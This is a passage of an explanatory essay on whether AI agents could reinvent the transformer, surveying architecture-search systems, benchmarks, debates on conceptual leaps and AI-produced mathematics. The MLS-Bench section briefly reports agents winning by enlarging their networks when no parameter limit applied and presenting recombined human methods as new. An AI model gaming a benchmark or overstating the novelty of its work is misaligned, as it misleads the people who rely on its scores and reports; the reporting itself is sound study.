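A second experiment dropped these restrictions. The search could use 58 operations in Predict and in Learn, and the parts could be any length. The task was to tell two classes of small images apart, and in 13 of 20 runs the result beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best program reached 84.1 percent accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2 for the two-layer network and 77.7 for a linear method. It added noise to its input, multiplied pairs of input values together, rescaled its gradients to a standard length and used weights summed over the whole of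 training. People had already published versions of all these techniques, but the search could not have learned them from text, so it rediscovered them.

The search ran on 10,000 processor cores. If it ran for the usual five days at the usual speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per core per second, it would have tested between 9 and 43 trillion programs. People then had to tune the constants in the winning program and clean up its code before they could tell what it did.

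These runs produced nothing close to a transformer, and they couldn't have in this setup. The programs had no loops or function calls, so each layer had to evolve separately, and the original transformer has twelve. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their programs couldn't even express a convolution. The tasks wouldn't have rewarded self-attention either. The program received each image as a list of numbers that a random matrix had mixed together, so relating one position to another wouldn't have helped.

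Each trial would take far longer if the task were translation. We estimated earlier that training the smaller transformer takes 8,250 seconds on a current GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would test about 520,000 candidates in five days. *AutoML-Zero* could test roughly 20 million to 80 million times as many. Blind evolution from arithmetic is therefore not a realistic route to the transformer.

### Starting from the transformer

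Three of the four *AutoML-Zero* researchers, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, had already worked on an easier problem. In 2019 they published the Evolved Transformer, which they produced by putting the transformer into the starting population of an evolutionary search and letting the search modify it. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes this as the pioneering use of architecture search on transformers.

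Even though the search started from the Transformer, it was expensive because every candidate network had to be trained from scratch. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost at up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's TPU chips. Its own method cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs and did slightly better in three of four runs. Methods of this type train one large network that contains all the options and learns how much weight to give each. They save a great deal of computation, but they can only choose from options that people have listed.

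*Primer* (2021) went back to a more open search, this time of transformer-like programs, and shows how much the starting point matters. Of random programs as long as a transformer, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Searching this space without a strong initial design was infeasible. Starting from the transformer, a search through about 25,000 candidates found two changes that helped consistently, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). One squares the output of the feed-forward network's activation function, the step that sets negative numbers to zero. The other adds small convolutions to the attention heads.

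These searches are evidence about improving a transformer, and both improvements are small edits like the ones that fill the speedrun records. Starting the same kind of search from RNNSearch would be a much better test of rediscovery. An evolutionary search has no memory of the transformer to remove, so the tester would only have to keep self-attention off the list of building blocks. We would still learn little about language models from the experiment, since random mutation doesn't draw on the literature of 2016.

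### Language models as designers

A language model can replace random mutation with educated guesses, so a search needs far fewer candidates.

| System | Size of the search | What the agents designed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesys | 1,162 designs, 1,062 of them verified by training | Language models of 14 to 350 million parameters | Some designs beat comparable transformers and Mamba-2 models on 6 of 9 tasks |
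| ASI-ARCH | 1,773 experiments | Linear attention | 105 designs that its builders rate as state of the art |
| AIRA-Compose | 11 agents, 24-hour budget | Arrangements of existing layer types | 14 designs, which beat Llama 3.2 at a billion parameters |

Genesys tested its designs on a "ladder of scales", training them at increasing sizes within a limited budget, and varied them with methods borrowed from genetic programming. The search took 86,000 agent interactions. Mamba-2, one of the rivals, is a newer relative of the recurrent network and can process a sequence in parallel during training. Winning six of nine tasks is limited evidence of a better design, since a design exactly as good as a single rival would win at least six by luck about a quarter of the time, and Genesys had more than a thousand designs to pick from. But the agents did write over a thousand networks that could be trained,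 which is seldom true of random programs.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, which worked on attention without the softmax, the form that Schmidhuber traces to 1991. It started from DeltaNet, an improved version of that form. Its best new design gained nearly three times as much over DeltaNet as Mamba-2 does. About 6 percent of the experiments produced one of the 105 designs, so even agents with a strong starting point and full knowledge of the field mostly failed.

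*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from Meta. In one, AIRA-Compose, agents arrange known kinds of layer, test the arrangements in networks with only millions of parameters, and scale the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. Some of these designs are variants of the transformer, and others combine it with Mamba. Compared with Llama 3.2, a model family designed by people at Meta, the best transformer variant improved accuracy by 2.4 percent and the best combined design by 3.8 percent. One of the transformer variants also scaled 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2. These results show that tests in small networks can identify designs that work well in much larger ones, at least when people have already shown that the layers work at scale.

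That condition matters a lot for a rediscovery test, because a list of parts that includes self-attention would give the agents the central invention. If AIRA-Compose were given the parts of 2016, it might have six slots to fill and four kinds of layer to choose from: LSTM, convolution, feed-forward network and self-attention. Of the 4⁶ = 4,096 possible arrangements, 2⁶ = 64 use only self-attention and feed-forward layers, so picking at random would produce one of these in every 64 attempts on average. The agents would still need to find a position signal and good settings.

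Agents had more freedom in AIRA-Design. Pepe and colleagues had 20 agents write new attention mechanisms for long inputs, and the results came within 2.3 percent of the best human designs at matching documents and 2.6 percent at classifying texts. This is closer to inventing a part than to arranging existing ones. But the agents were inventing variants of attention, and people had already published hundreds of those over the preceding years.

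The strangest designs come from a different approach, described in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026). An agent examines a transformer's internal state during training and inserts small programs, called code layers, where the network fails to learn something. One layer lets the network compute gradients of its own internal vectors and use them to correct itself within a single pass. On a collection of classical algorithms, an ordinary transformer solved problems of the sizes it was trained on but reached only 33 percent accuracy at sizes in between. Code layers raised this to 79 percent. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a layer for itself, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 percent.

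An agent that can diagnose a fault inside a network and write a new component to repair it has some of the abilities the 2017 team needed. But doubleAI's experiments add code layers and leave the transformer in place, whereas removing the recurrent networks from a translator would mean replacing its main component.

### Tuning, recombining and inventing

The systems above report their best designs, which says little about how often an agent has a good idea. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, measured this more systematically with 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task an agent has to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a part of a network, and gets the complete code of at least three strong human methods. It can't search the web or alter the evaluation, and a limit on the number of parameters keeps it from winning with a larger network. (Without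 the limit, some agents did just that.)

On each measurement, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores in those settings. A method that scores 60, 60 and 0 gets 0, so a trick that works on only one dataset scores 0. Across tasks, the best human method averages 42.6 instead of 50, because often no single method is the best in every setting.

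Agents could take 20 actions and test their code three times. The table gives their average scores. The last column covers the 11 tasks on deep learning, which include network architectures.

| Designer | All areas, first test | All areas, final | Deep learning, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 31.6 |
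| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 30.9 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 | 41.3 |

No agent matched the human methods overall, although each could see the code for those methods and could have submitted a copy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro beat them in deep learning, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat them in robotics and optimization. All five models are older than those that did best in the speedruns, so current agents would probably score higher.

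Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined components of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Entirely new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should work. Lyu and colleagues also compared each submission's code with the human methods. Submissions that resembled better methods tended to score higher, most clearly for the three weakest models. Those three improved when they were prompted to tune instead of propose a new method, while Claude and Gemini did about equally well either way.

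The transformer itself combined published parts, so recombination shouldn't count against an agent trying to reinvent it. An expert who compared the 2017 design with the code of RNNSearch and ByteNet might well have called it a recombination too. The transformer stood out for the choice of which parts to keep, the reason for that choice, and the testing that made the design work. Agents did worse on these three points.

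In one experiment, on five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with a budget that the agent could divide among up to 20 smaller ones, using networks of 51 to 345 million parameters. Human researchers work this way, and it gave the agents more options, but their scores generally fell and only GPT-5.4 improved. Adding web search, textbook theory or the reasoning behind the human methods helped only a little. If the same holds for an agent with the literature of 2016, its main difficulty may be deciding what to test rather than finding the relevant papers.

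The rules that make *MLS-Bench* fair would also make it hard for an agent to reinvent the transformer. Agents can edit only as much code as is needed to implement every established method. In a 2016 translation task whose established methods were all recurrent, the editable part might be only the inside of the recurrent unit, so an agent couldn't remove the recurrence. Settings such as batch size must also stay within ranges shared by all methods, which would probably suit LSTMs better than an unfamiliar network.

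### One agent and about a hundred experiments

Scores also don't show how an agent's ideas develop over weeks of work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records this for a single agent that ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent chose the changes, wrote the code, ran the training and interpreted the results. People wrote the brief, moved the agent on to harder datasets and stepped in when it got stuck.

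The agent's task was to improve an unusual vision transformer. Vision transformers represent an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. Attention normally compares positions, but in this network it had to compare channels, and only convolutions could mix information between positions. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this design because the published recipes for vision transformers wouldn't apply directly.

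The agent had to change one thing at a time, keeping the change if accuracy rose and undoing it otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 percent. The agent gained 21.4 of those 26.9 points in its first experiment, when it added a feed-forward network to each attention block. Every standard transformer has these networks, and the code already included them as an option, so the agent only had to change a setting. An agent that knows the transformer can make that choice from memory.

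Progress then slowed. Nine of the first 13 changes helped, but only six of the next 29 did, and those six helped by an average of 0.17 points. In response, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to papers and code repositories, told it to justify its ideas from the literature, and allowed it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rather than settings rose from 5 to 76 percent. They call tool access the most important factor, but their new instructions called for this same shift, so it is unclear how much the papers contributed.

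They list six established findings that the agent reached through its own experiments:

| Finding | Evidence on CIFAR-10 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One attention head works better than several when attention compares channels | Several heads: −1.13 and, in a later test, −0.36 |
| Feed-forward networks are essential even in a network built on channel attention | Network without them: −1.07 |
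| Randomly skipping layers during training hurts a network that hasn't yet fitted its data | Skipping removed: +0.46 |
| Convolutions that supply position information work best at a medium size | From 3×3 to 5×5: +0.16; from 5×5 to 7×7: −0.26 |
| A simplified form of layer normalization isn't an equal substitute | −0.23 |
| Depth is worth more than width | Fewer, wider blocks: −0.10 |

The smaller differences are weak evidence because the agent ran most experiments only once. If it used the standard test set of 10,000 images, a difference of 0.10 points is ten images. The agent once kept a change that gained 0.01 points, or one image, and later discarded another with the same gain. "Rediscovery" is also too strong a word, because although the agent hadn't looked up these findings before its experiments, its underlying model was probably trained on text about all of them. Safdar and Saadeldin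 leave open whether it was repeating patterns from its training data.

The result about attention heads is the most interesting because it contradicts what the model would have read most often. Several heads usually work better than one in ordinary transformers, but the agent tried several, found them worse and explained why. Each channel in this network is a list of its values at every position, so on a 7×7 grid it has 49 numbers. Splitting them among four heads leaves each head only about 12 numbers to compare, from only part of the image. The agent followed its measurements instead of the standard advice. A model reinventing the transformer in 2016 would have to do the same, when the standard advice was to use recurrence.

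The agent was much less willing to explore. The brief named several directions that it never took up on its own:

- combining several networks, and repeating runs to measure noise
- training on easier material first
- mixing channels with linear attention or with relatives of Mamba
- letting each channel attend to only a few others
- learning from a larger network

Instead, it stayed close to whatever had worked last. It tried some of these ideas only after people pressed it for bolder proposals and gave it a list of five, all of which it then adapted. The translation literature in 2016 contained many more ideas, and a model working from it would have had nobody to suggest attention without recurrence.

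The last phase used ImageNet, a far larger set of images, and only two of 18 changes helped. The better one, a more efficient form of attention taken from a 2020 paper, raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent, but it also made the network 20 percent larger, which may account for the gain. The next five experiments were variations on this change, and all failed. The agent's notes from this period included the instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but the agent then proposed another small variation.

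Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule that every change must raise the score immediately. They didn't run a second agent under different rules, so they can't separate the rule's effect from the model's tendencies. Some of the caution surely came from the model, since it went back to small changes after bold ones failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

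The rule alone could prevent an agent from reinventing the transformer. If an agent replaced the LSTMs in a 2016 translator with self-attention, the score might well fall because self-attention ignores word order, and the agent would undo the change. If it added a position signal first, the score wouldn't improve because the LSTMs already read the words in order, and the agent would undo that change too. The transformer needs both changes, but neither looks useful alone. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest letting agents develop several designs in parallel and occasionally requiring a bold experiment, which would help here, though they haven't tested either.

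Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was also slow to revisit its settings. Blending pairs of training images hurt the agent's network on CIFAR-10 but helped a larger version on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. The agent carried over its CIFAR-10 setting and reconsidered it only after a person told it to retune.

### What designers that know the transformer can show

All the language models in these experiments had read about the transformer, and most started from one, so their successes can't show that a model would think of self-attention without having read about it. They are better evidence about the later stages of a rediscovery: building a network, finding out why it fails and judging whether it is worth keeping. There is now strong evidence that agents can write unfamiliar networks that train, and some of these outperform good human designs. The agents' judgment is weaker, especially about which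 experiments to run and when to abandon a line of work.

A model that seldom invents anything with today's knowledge could still improve on the recurrent translation networks of 2016, even with only the knowledge of that time, because those networks were easier to improve. They had a large weakness that one redesign could remove, whereas researchers have already spent nine years refining the transformer, mostly in small steps.

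No company appears to have announced a leading model whose overall architecture came from an AI system, and in November 2026 doubleAI still called architecture "the last hand-designed piece". The leading companies publish little about their designs, so some may use AI-designed architectures without saying so. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system found a 23 percent speedup that reduced the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent, but this made an existing design run faster and didn't replace it.

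Small components found by automated search have spread more widely. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le searched for better activation functions and found one they named Swish, which multiplies its input by a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. People had already proposed the same function under another name, so the search had rediscovered it. Llama and many other open models use Swish in their feed-forward networks, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models use the squared activation that *Primer* found. Both activation functions replace only one part of the transformer.

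## New discoveries by AI, and the argument that language models cannot make conceptual leaps

Activation functions like Swish are small parts of networks that people designed. Some researchers think language models will never get much further than finding such parts, because a new theory or a new kind of design requires a conceptual leap they can't make. If these researchers are right, a language model would fail even a perfectly clean test. But in 2026 AI systems also settled many open problems in mathematics, so this claim can now be compared with results that no training text contained.

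### Why Zahavy thinks language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference to make the argument.

Translation can illustrate deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If long sentences get bad translations and this sentence is long, its translation will be bad. Induction infers the rule from many cases, such as a thousand long sentences with bad translations. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation, for example that a single vector can't hold a whole sentence. The explanation goes beyond the data, since none of the thousand sentences mentions vectors.

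Zahavy argues first that induction could not have produced general relativity, because almost no observations contradicted Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight and its resistance to being pushed are proportional, as the theory assumes. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose long axis turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts, while the planet travels roughly 540 million seconds of arc around the Sun. Astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a simpler fix than curving space. Zahavy is arguing here against Schmidhuber's 2008 theory that discovery is a form of data compression.

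Deduction couldn't have done it either, since it needs premises. Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the final equations, and that it might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. A model could also notice that Maxwell's theory of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. But according to Zahavy, it couldn't produce the equivalence principle, the premise that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region.

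Einstein reached that premise by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", in which a person acts on an imagined scene, notices what would happen and looks for an explanation. A language model has been trained on text about falling but has no experience of it, so on this view it cannot run the thought experiment. Zahavy suggests connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act, such as those generated by Google's Genie.

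The argument depends mostly on the claim about experience, and the evidence for that claim is one discovery, as its discoverer remembered it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers Max Planck's discovery as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy in fixed portions because this let him derive a formula for heat radiation, and no bodily sensation suggests that it does. The paper concludes that physical experience may be enough for abduction in some cases but doesn't seem necessary in all. The premise about missing data is also weaker than it looks. Zahavy says that Einstein set out to resolve a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the field theories of electromagnetism. That conflict is also an error signal, and a reader could find it in books.

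*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* also makes a point in Zahavy's favor. A model that proposes a good hypothesis may not have performed abduction, because its training text is full of finished theories and explanations that it can adapt. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats the question as open because laboratory experiments have now confirmed some predictions from hypotheses proposed by Google's Co-Scientist system.

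*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the dispute measurable. It divides a conceptual leap into four steps and tests the first two with problems in which the usual answer violates a stated condition and only one other structure is correct. Several models abandoned the usual answer and found the right one. But the problems supplied the condition, much as a tester would by asking for a translator "without recurrence". The paper formalizes the other two steps without measuring them and leaves open how a model would come up with the conditions and the range of possible answers by itself.

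### Wolf's obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, reaches a similar conclusion from the way models are trained. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf recalls being a student who could predict exam questions, and then a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't in a book. Developers train and grade language models on questions with known answers, so Wolf expects the models to turn out like that student, filling in gaps between things people already know without raising the possibility that everyone is wrong. Wolf writes that Copernicus went against "all his training dataset". Fortune (2025) reported a shorter version of the argument, that mastering Go is impressive but inventing a game like Go is harder.

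Wolf wrote in early 2025 that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. They have since done so. But he also predicted that a model would soon find an unusually elegant proof, and said this wouldn't be the kind of breakthrough he meant, so success on a known mathematical problem doesn't refute him. He proposes testing a model on a recent discovery it can't have read about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. The experiments with withheld results come close to this test, but in most of them the testers supply the question.

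### Whether the argument applies to the transformer

Machine translation researchers had the kind of data that Zahavy says was lacking for general relativity. Recurrent translators had large faults that anyone could measure, and researchers could compare designs by BLEU score and training time. The transformer's designers could test a design in half a day, whereas Einstein waited until 1919 for astronomers to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. Zahavy contrasts Einstein with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trying to raise a score. The transformer's designers also had a score to guide them, although some of the necessary changes would have lowered it at first.

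Physical experience also matters less here, because thinking of a network without recurrence doesn't require imagining a physical event such as falling. Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences and suggests that in mathematics or computer science the relevant experience may be of abstract structures, though he still thinks every field requires a jump. An agent can get experience of neural networks by training one, looking inside it, removing a part and seeing what changes. So even if Zahavy is right that reading isn't enough, his conclusion applies to a model that only answers questions, but doesn't obviously apply to an agent with GPUs.

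Wolf's objection is stronger. Most of the writing on translation in a 2016 model's training data would have treated recurrent networks as the normal choice, and a model trained to give approved answers would tend to propose a better LSTM. But ByteNet had already dropped recurrence, and Parikh and colleagues had used attention without it, so the model would have had to follow a minority of its sources rather than contradict all of them.

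Zahavy's argument does apply to recognizing how important the design was. In June 2017 the team had results only for translation and grammatical parsing, so anyone who believed the same network would become the basis of general-purpose chatbots was going far beyond what the data supported.

### Results that nobody had

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems. About 234 of the 372 results (63 percent) are full solutions, which is 6 percent of the problems attempted. Most of the other results are special cases. Each result cost very roughly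 $100 to $1,000.

One of OpenAI's largest results concerns matrix multiplication, for which Strassen's seven products gave the first fast method. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. The ordinary method gives an exponent of 3, Strassen's gives about 2.81, and by 2024 people had lowered this to about 2.371. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, these exponents give a trillion, 170 billion and 3 billion operations. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which would give 100 million operations. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, which gives a billion.

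*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the proof. The first, from October 2, shows that 9/4 is achievable. It uses a theory of Strassen's about tensors, which here are three-dimensional tables that record which products contribute to which outputs. The model derived the bound from how polynomial multiplication behaves in that theory. Several mathematicians then reached the same bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete algorithm.

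The second half, a 111-page paper from November 24, shows that no faster algorithm exists. It assumes that one does and uses it to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Applying the algorithm repeatedly would make the network smaller than a separately proved minimum, so the algorithm can't exist. To control the shrinking, the model assigned every tensor a number that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, the important case is a figure with three equal arms, whose proportions give an exponent of exactly 9/4. The paper also proves that any formal circuit for the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 2 × 2 matrices, this means only that at least three are necessary, while Strassen's method uses seven, so the bound matters mainly for large matrices.

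In October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Maier places the proof in the same machine-generated collection as the matrix multiplication work and a result on the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies Kakeya, which people had proved in three dimensions only the year before. The local smoothing proof confirmed what specialists had believed, unlike the matrix multiplication result, which overturned their expectation.

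### New concepts or new combinations

The first half of the 9/4 proof looks like a combination of known ideas. Strassen's theory and the facts about polynomials were already available, and other mathematicians soon found their own proofs. The second half also uses known material, including sorting networks, but the price of a tensor is hard to describe as a rearrangement of earlier ideas. Before this proof, the best results showed only that the number of products is at least a constant times n², which means only that the exponent is at least 2.

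The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". An OpenAI proof extended Henry Yuen's work on quantum games, and his view in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is more divided. He writes that specialists in neighboring fields probably know all the techniques between them. But he also describes "a leap of intuition" in the model's published reasoning, which goes straight from the problem to the right construction with no explanation of where the construction came from.

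The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture is also hard to classify. Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's system showed that the number can grow faster than he had thought. vzocca explains in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the argument drew on three distinct bodies of mathematics, which makes it a good example of the connections Wolf said models weren't making. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "clever" and "elegant".

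There may be no sharp line between combining known ideas and inventing new ones. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that neither induction, deduction nor abduction alone explains where new mathematics comes from, and treats Zahavy's scheme as a starting point. Yuen's description would fit the transformer fairly well, since its components were also collectively known and the hard part was seeing which of them to use. By that standard, models have now made roughly the right kind of leap, although in mathematics rather than network design.

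Models have also contradicted their training text. A model that had read about matrix multiplication would have learned that many experts expected its exponent to be 2, and one that had read about unit distances would have learned Erdős's conjecture. This counts against Wolf's picture of models as obedient students. However, mathematicians label their conjectures as unproven, which gives readers a reason to doubt them. Most 2016 papers on machine translation used recurrence without presenting it as a conjecture.

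Recognizing that a result is important seems to be a separate ability from producing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the November work on matrix multiplication also answered another old question. On the way to its main theorem, the model proved that checking whether all items in a list are different takes a circuit whose size grows faster than the list. Earlier bounds for such problems had grown only in proportion to the list. Two outside mathematicians noticed the answer, which OpenAI had missed. A model could similarly build a working self-attention translator and report only a gain of two BLEU points, without recognizing the importance of the design.

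### When a new finding may not be independent

An unpublished finding can still reach a model through a user's conversations with it. For example, a university team might discuss its unpublished work on a new enzyme system with a chatbot. Some months later, the company that makes the chatbot might announce that its agents have found the same system by searching public DNA databases.

Publication dates would reveal no problem in such a case. But the company might have trained the model on the team's conversations, or an employee who knew of the work might have steered the search. The two groups might also have found the same thing independently, as often happens when the data are available to everyone. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right without the training records and the full instructions to the agents.

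A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows a subtler form of the problem. On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians found the proof, and that it was checked in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) adds that the dispute has made researchers ask whether they can safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished work.

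Even if the allegation were true, the leak would have given the model only a hint about which problem was ready to be solved and how to approach it, not the proof itself. By the measure in *Priced Guidance*, picking one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize problems takes 2.6 bits if all six seem equally promising, and naming a method could add many more. A person who has heard a rumor can give a model such a hint without anyone sharing a document.

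In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel argues that claims about new science by language models aren't properly scientific, partly because outsiders can't search the training data to verify that a finding is new. For the mathematics, this affects only who deserves the credit, since a checked proof is correct wherever the idea came from. But a rediscovery test is supposed to measure independence, so not knowing where an idea came from affects the result. Testers therefore need to record everything that people told the agents, including why they chose the problem.

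### From a stated problem to a research direction

Mathematics suits AI because people have already written down thousands of precise questions, and a computer can check an answer completely. A system can therefore try many wild ideas and keep only those that work. But Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for only 42 percent of the 372 results, and OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that had no Lean proof after someone found a sign error.

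A tester could pose part of the transformer problem as the question, "Is there a network that scores at least 27 BLEU on English-to-German after at most 5 × 10¹⁸ operations of training?" Anyone could check a proposed network by training it, and the smaller transformer would qualify. The question resembles a request for a counterexample, and 78 of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results are counterexamples. Those results are therefore evidence that a strong model could find such a network if asked.

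The test would still be less reliable than a proof checker. A proof checker accepts a correct proof every time, but a good network fails this test if its learning rate is bad, so a system can't safely discard an idea after one failure. Each check also takes about two hours on a GPU. And the question is itself a hint to the agent that a network that scores high and uses little compute may exist.

Published successes are also weak evidence of how well a system chooses its problems. After OpenAI announced ten major results in August, Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A low success rate matters little when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and a machine can grade it. But in a research field, pursuing a bad direction can take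 up a year, and finding out that it was bad may take even longer.

### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies use models to do AI research, so they can see which parts the models handle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 its model Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a more open-ended project, agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring,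 and the resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tested judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If these rates held in general, researchers would have to be on a detour at more than two thirds of decision points for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time. The model is good at catching mistakes, but these results are not evidence that it could direct the research.

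OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday worked by a person in its research organization. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

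Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded to automate AI research, published its first results in June 2026. Its system proposes ideas, writes the code, tests it and decides what to try next. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports new records on three benchmarks.

| Task | Best earlier result | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model for five minutes on one GPU (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
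| NanoGPT speedrun (seconds) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Make 235 GPU programs faster (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The speedrun gain is 2.8 percent, on a program that people had been improving for two years. *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the changes. The most interesting one, from the five-minute task, adds stored vectors for pairs and triples of neighboring words to the values in attention. The system took the oldest tool in language modeling, runs of neighboring words, and used it inside a transformer in a form that nobody had published. This is a clever recombination, but the system kept the transformer and worked toward goals that people had set in advance.

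All three companies say that people choose the goal and AI does a growing share of the rest. Anthropic argues that this may be enough for fast progress. It names the transformer as one of the few "eureka!" moments in recent AI and says that such ideas arrive years apart. Most of the progress in between, it says, comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. Willison (2026) quotes a company text, apparently from Anthropic, that goes further and predicts that Claude will discover "compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is a change that gives the same result with less computation, and the transformer was a very large one.

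Anthropic also considers a future in which progress stalls because more data and computation can't produce good judgment. It thinks this is unlikely, but says that getting past such a barrier might take a new design to replace the transformer. Nobody could set a target score for that design in advance, and Anthropic's own measurements suggest that choosing what to aim for is still the part of research its models are worst at.
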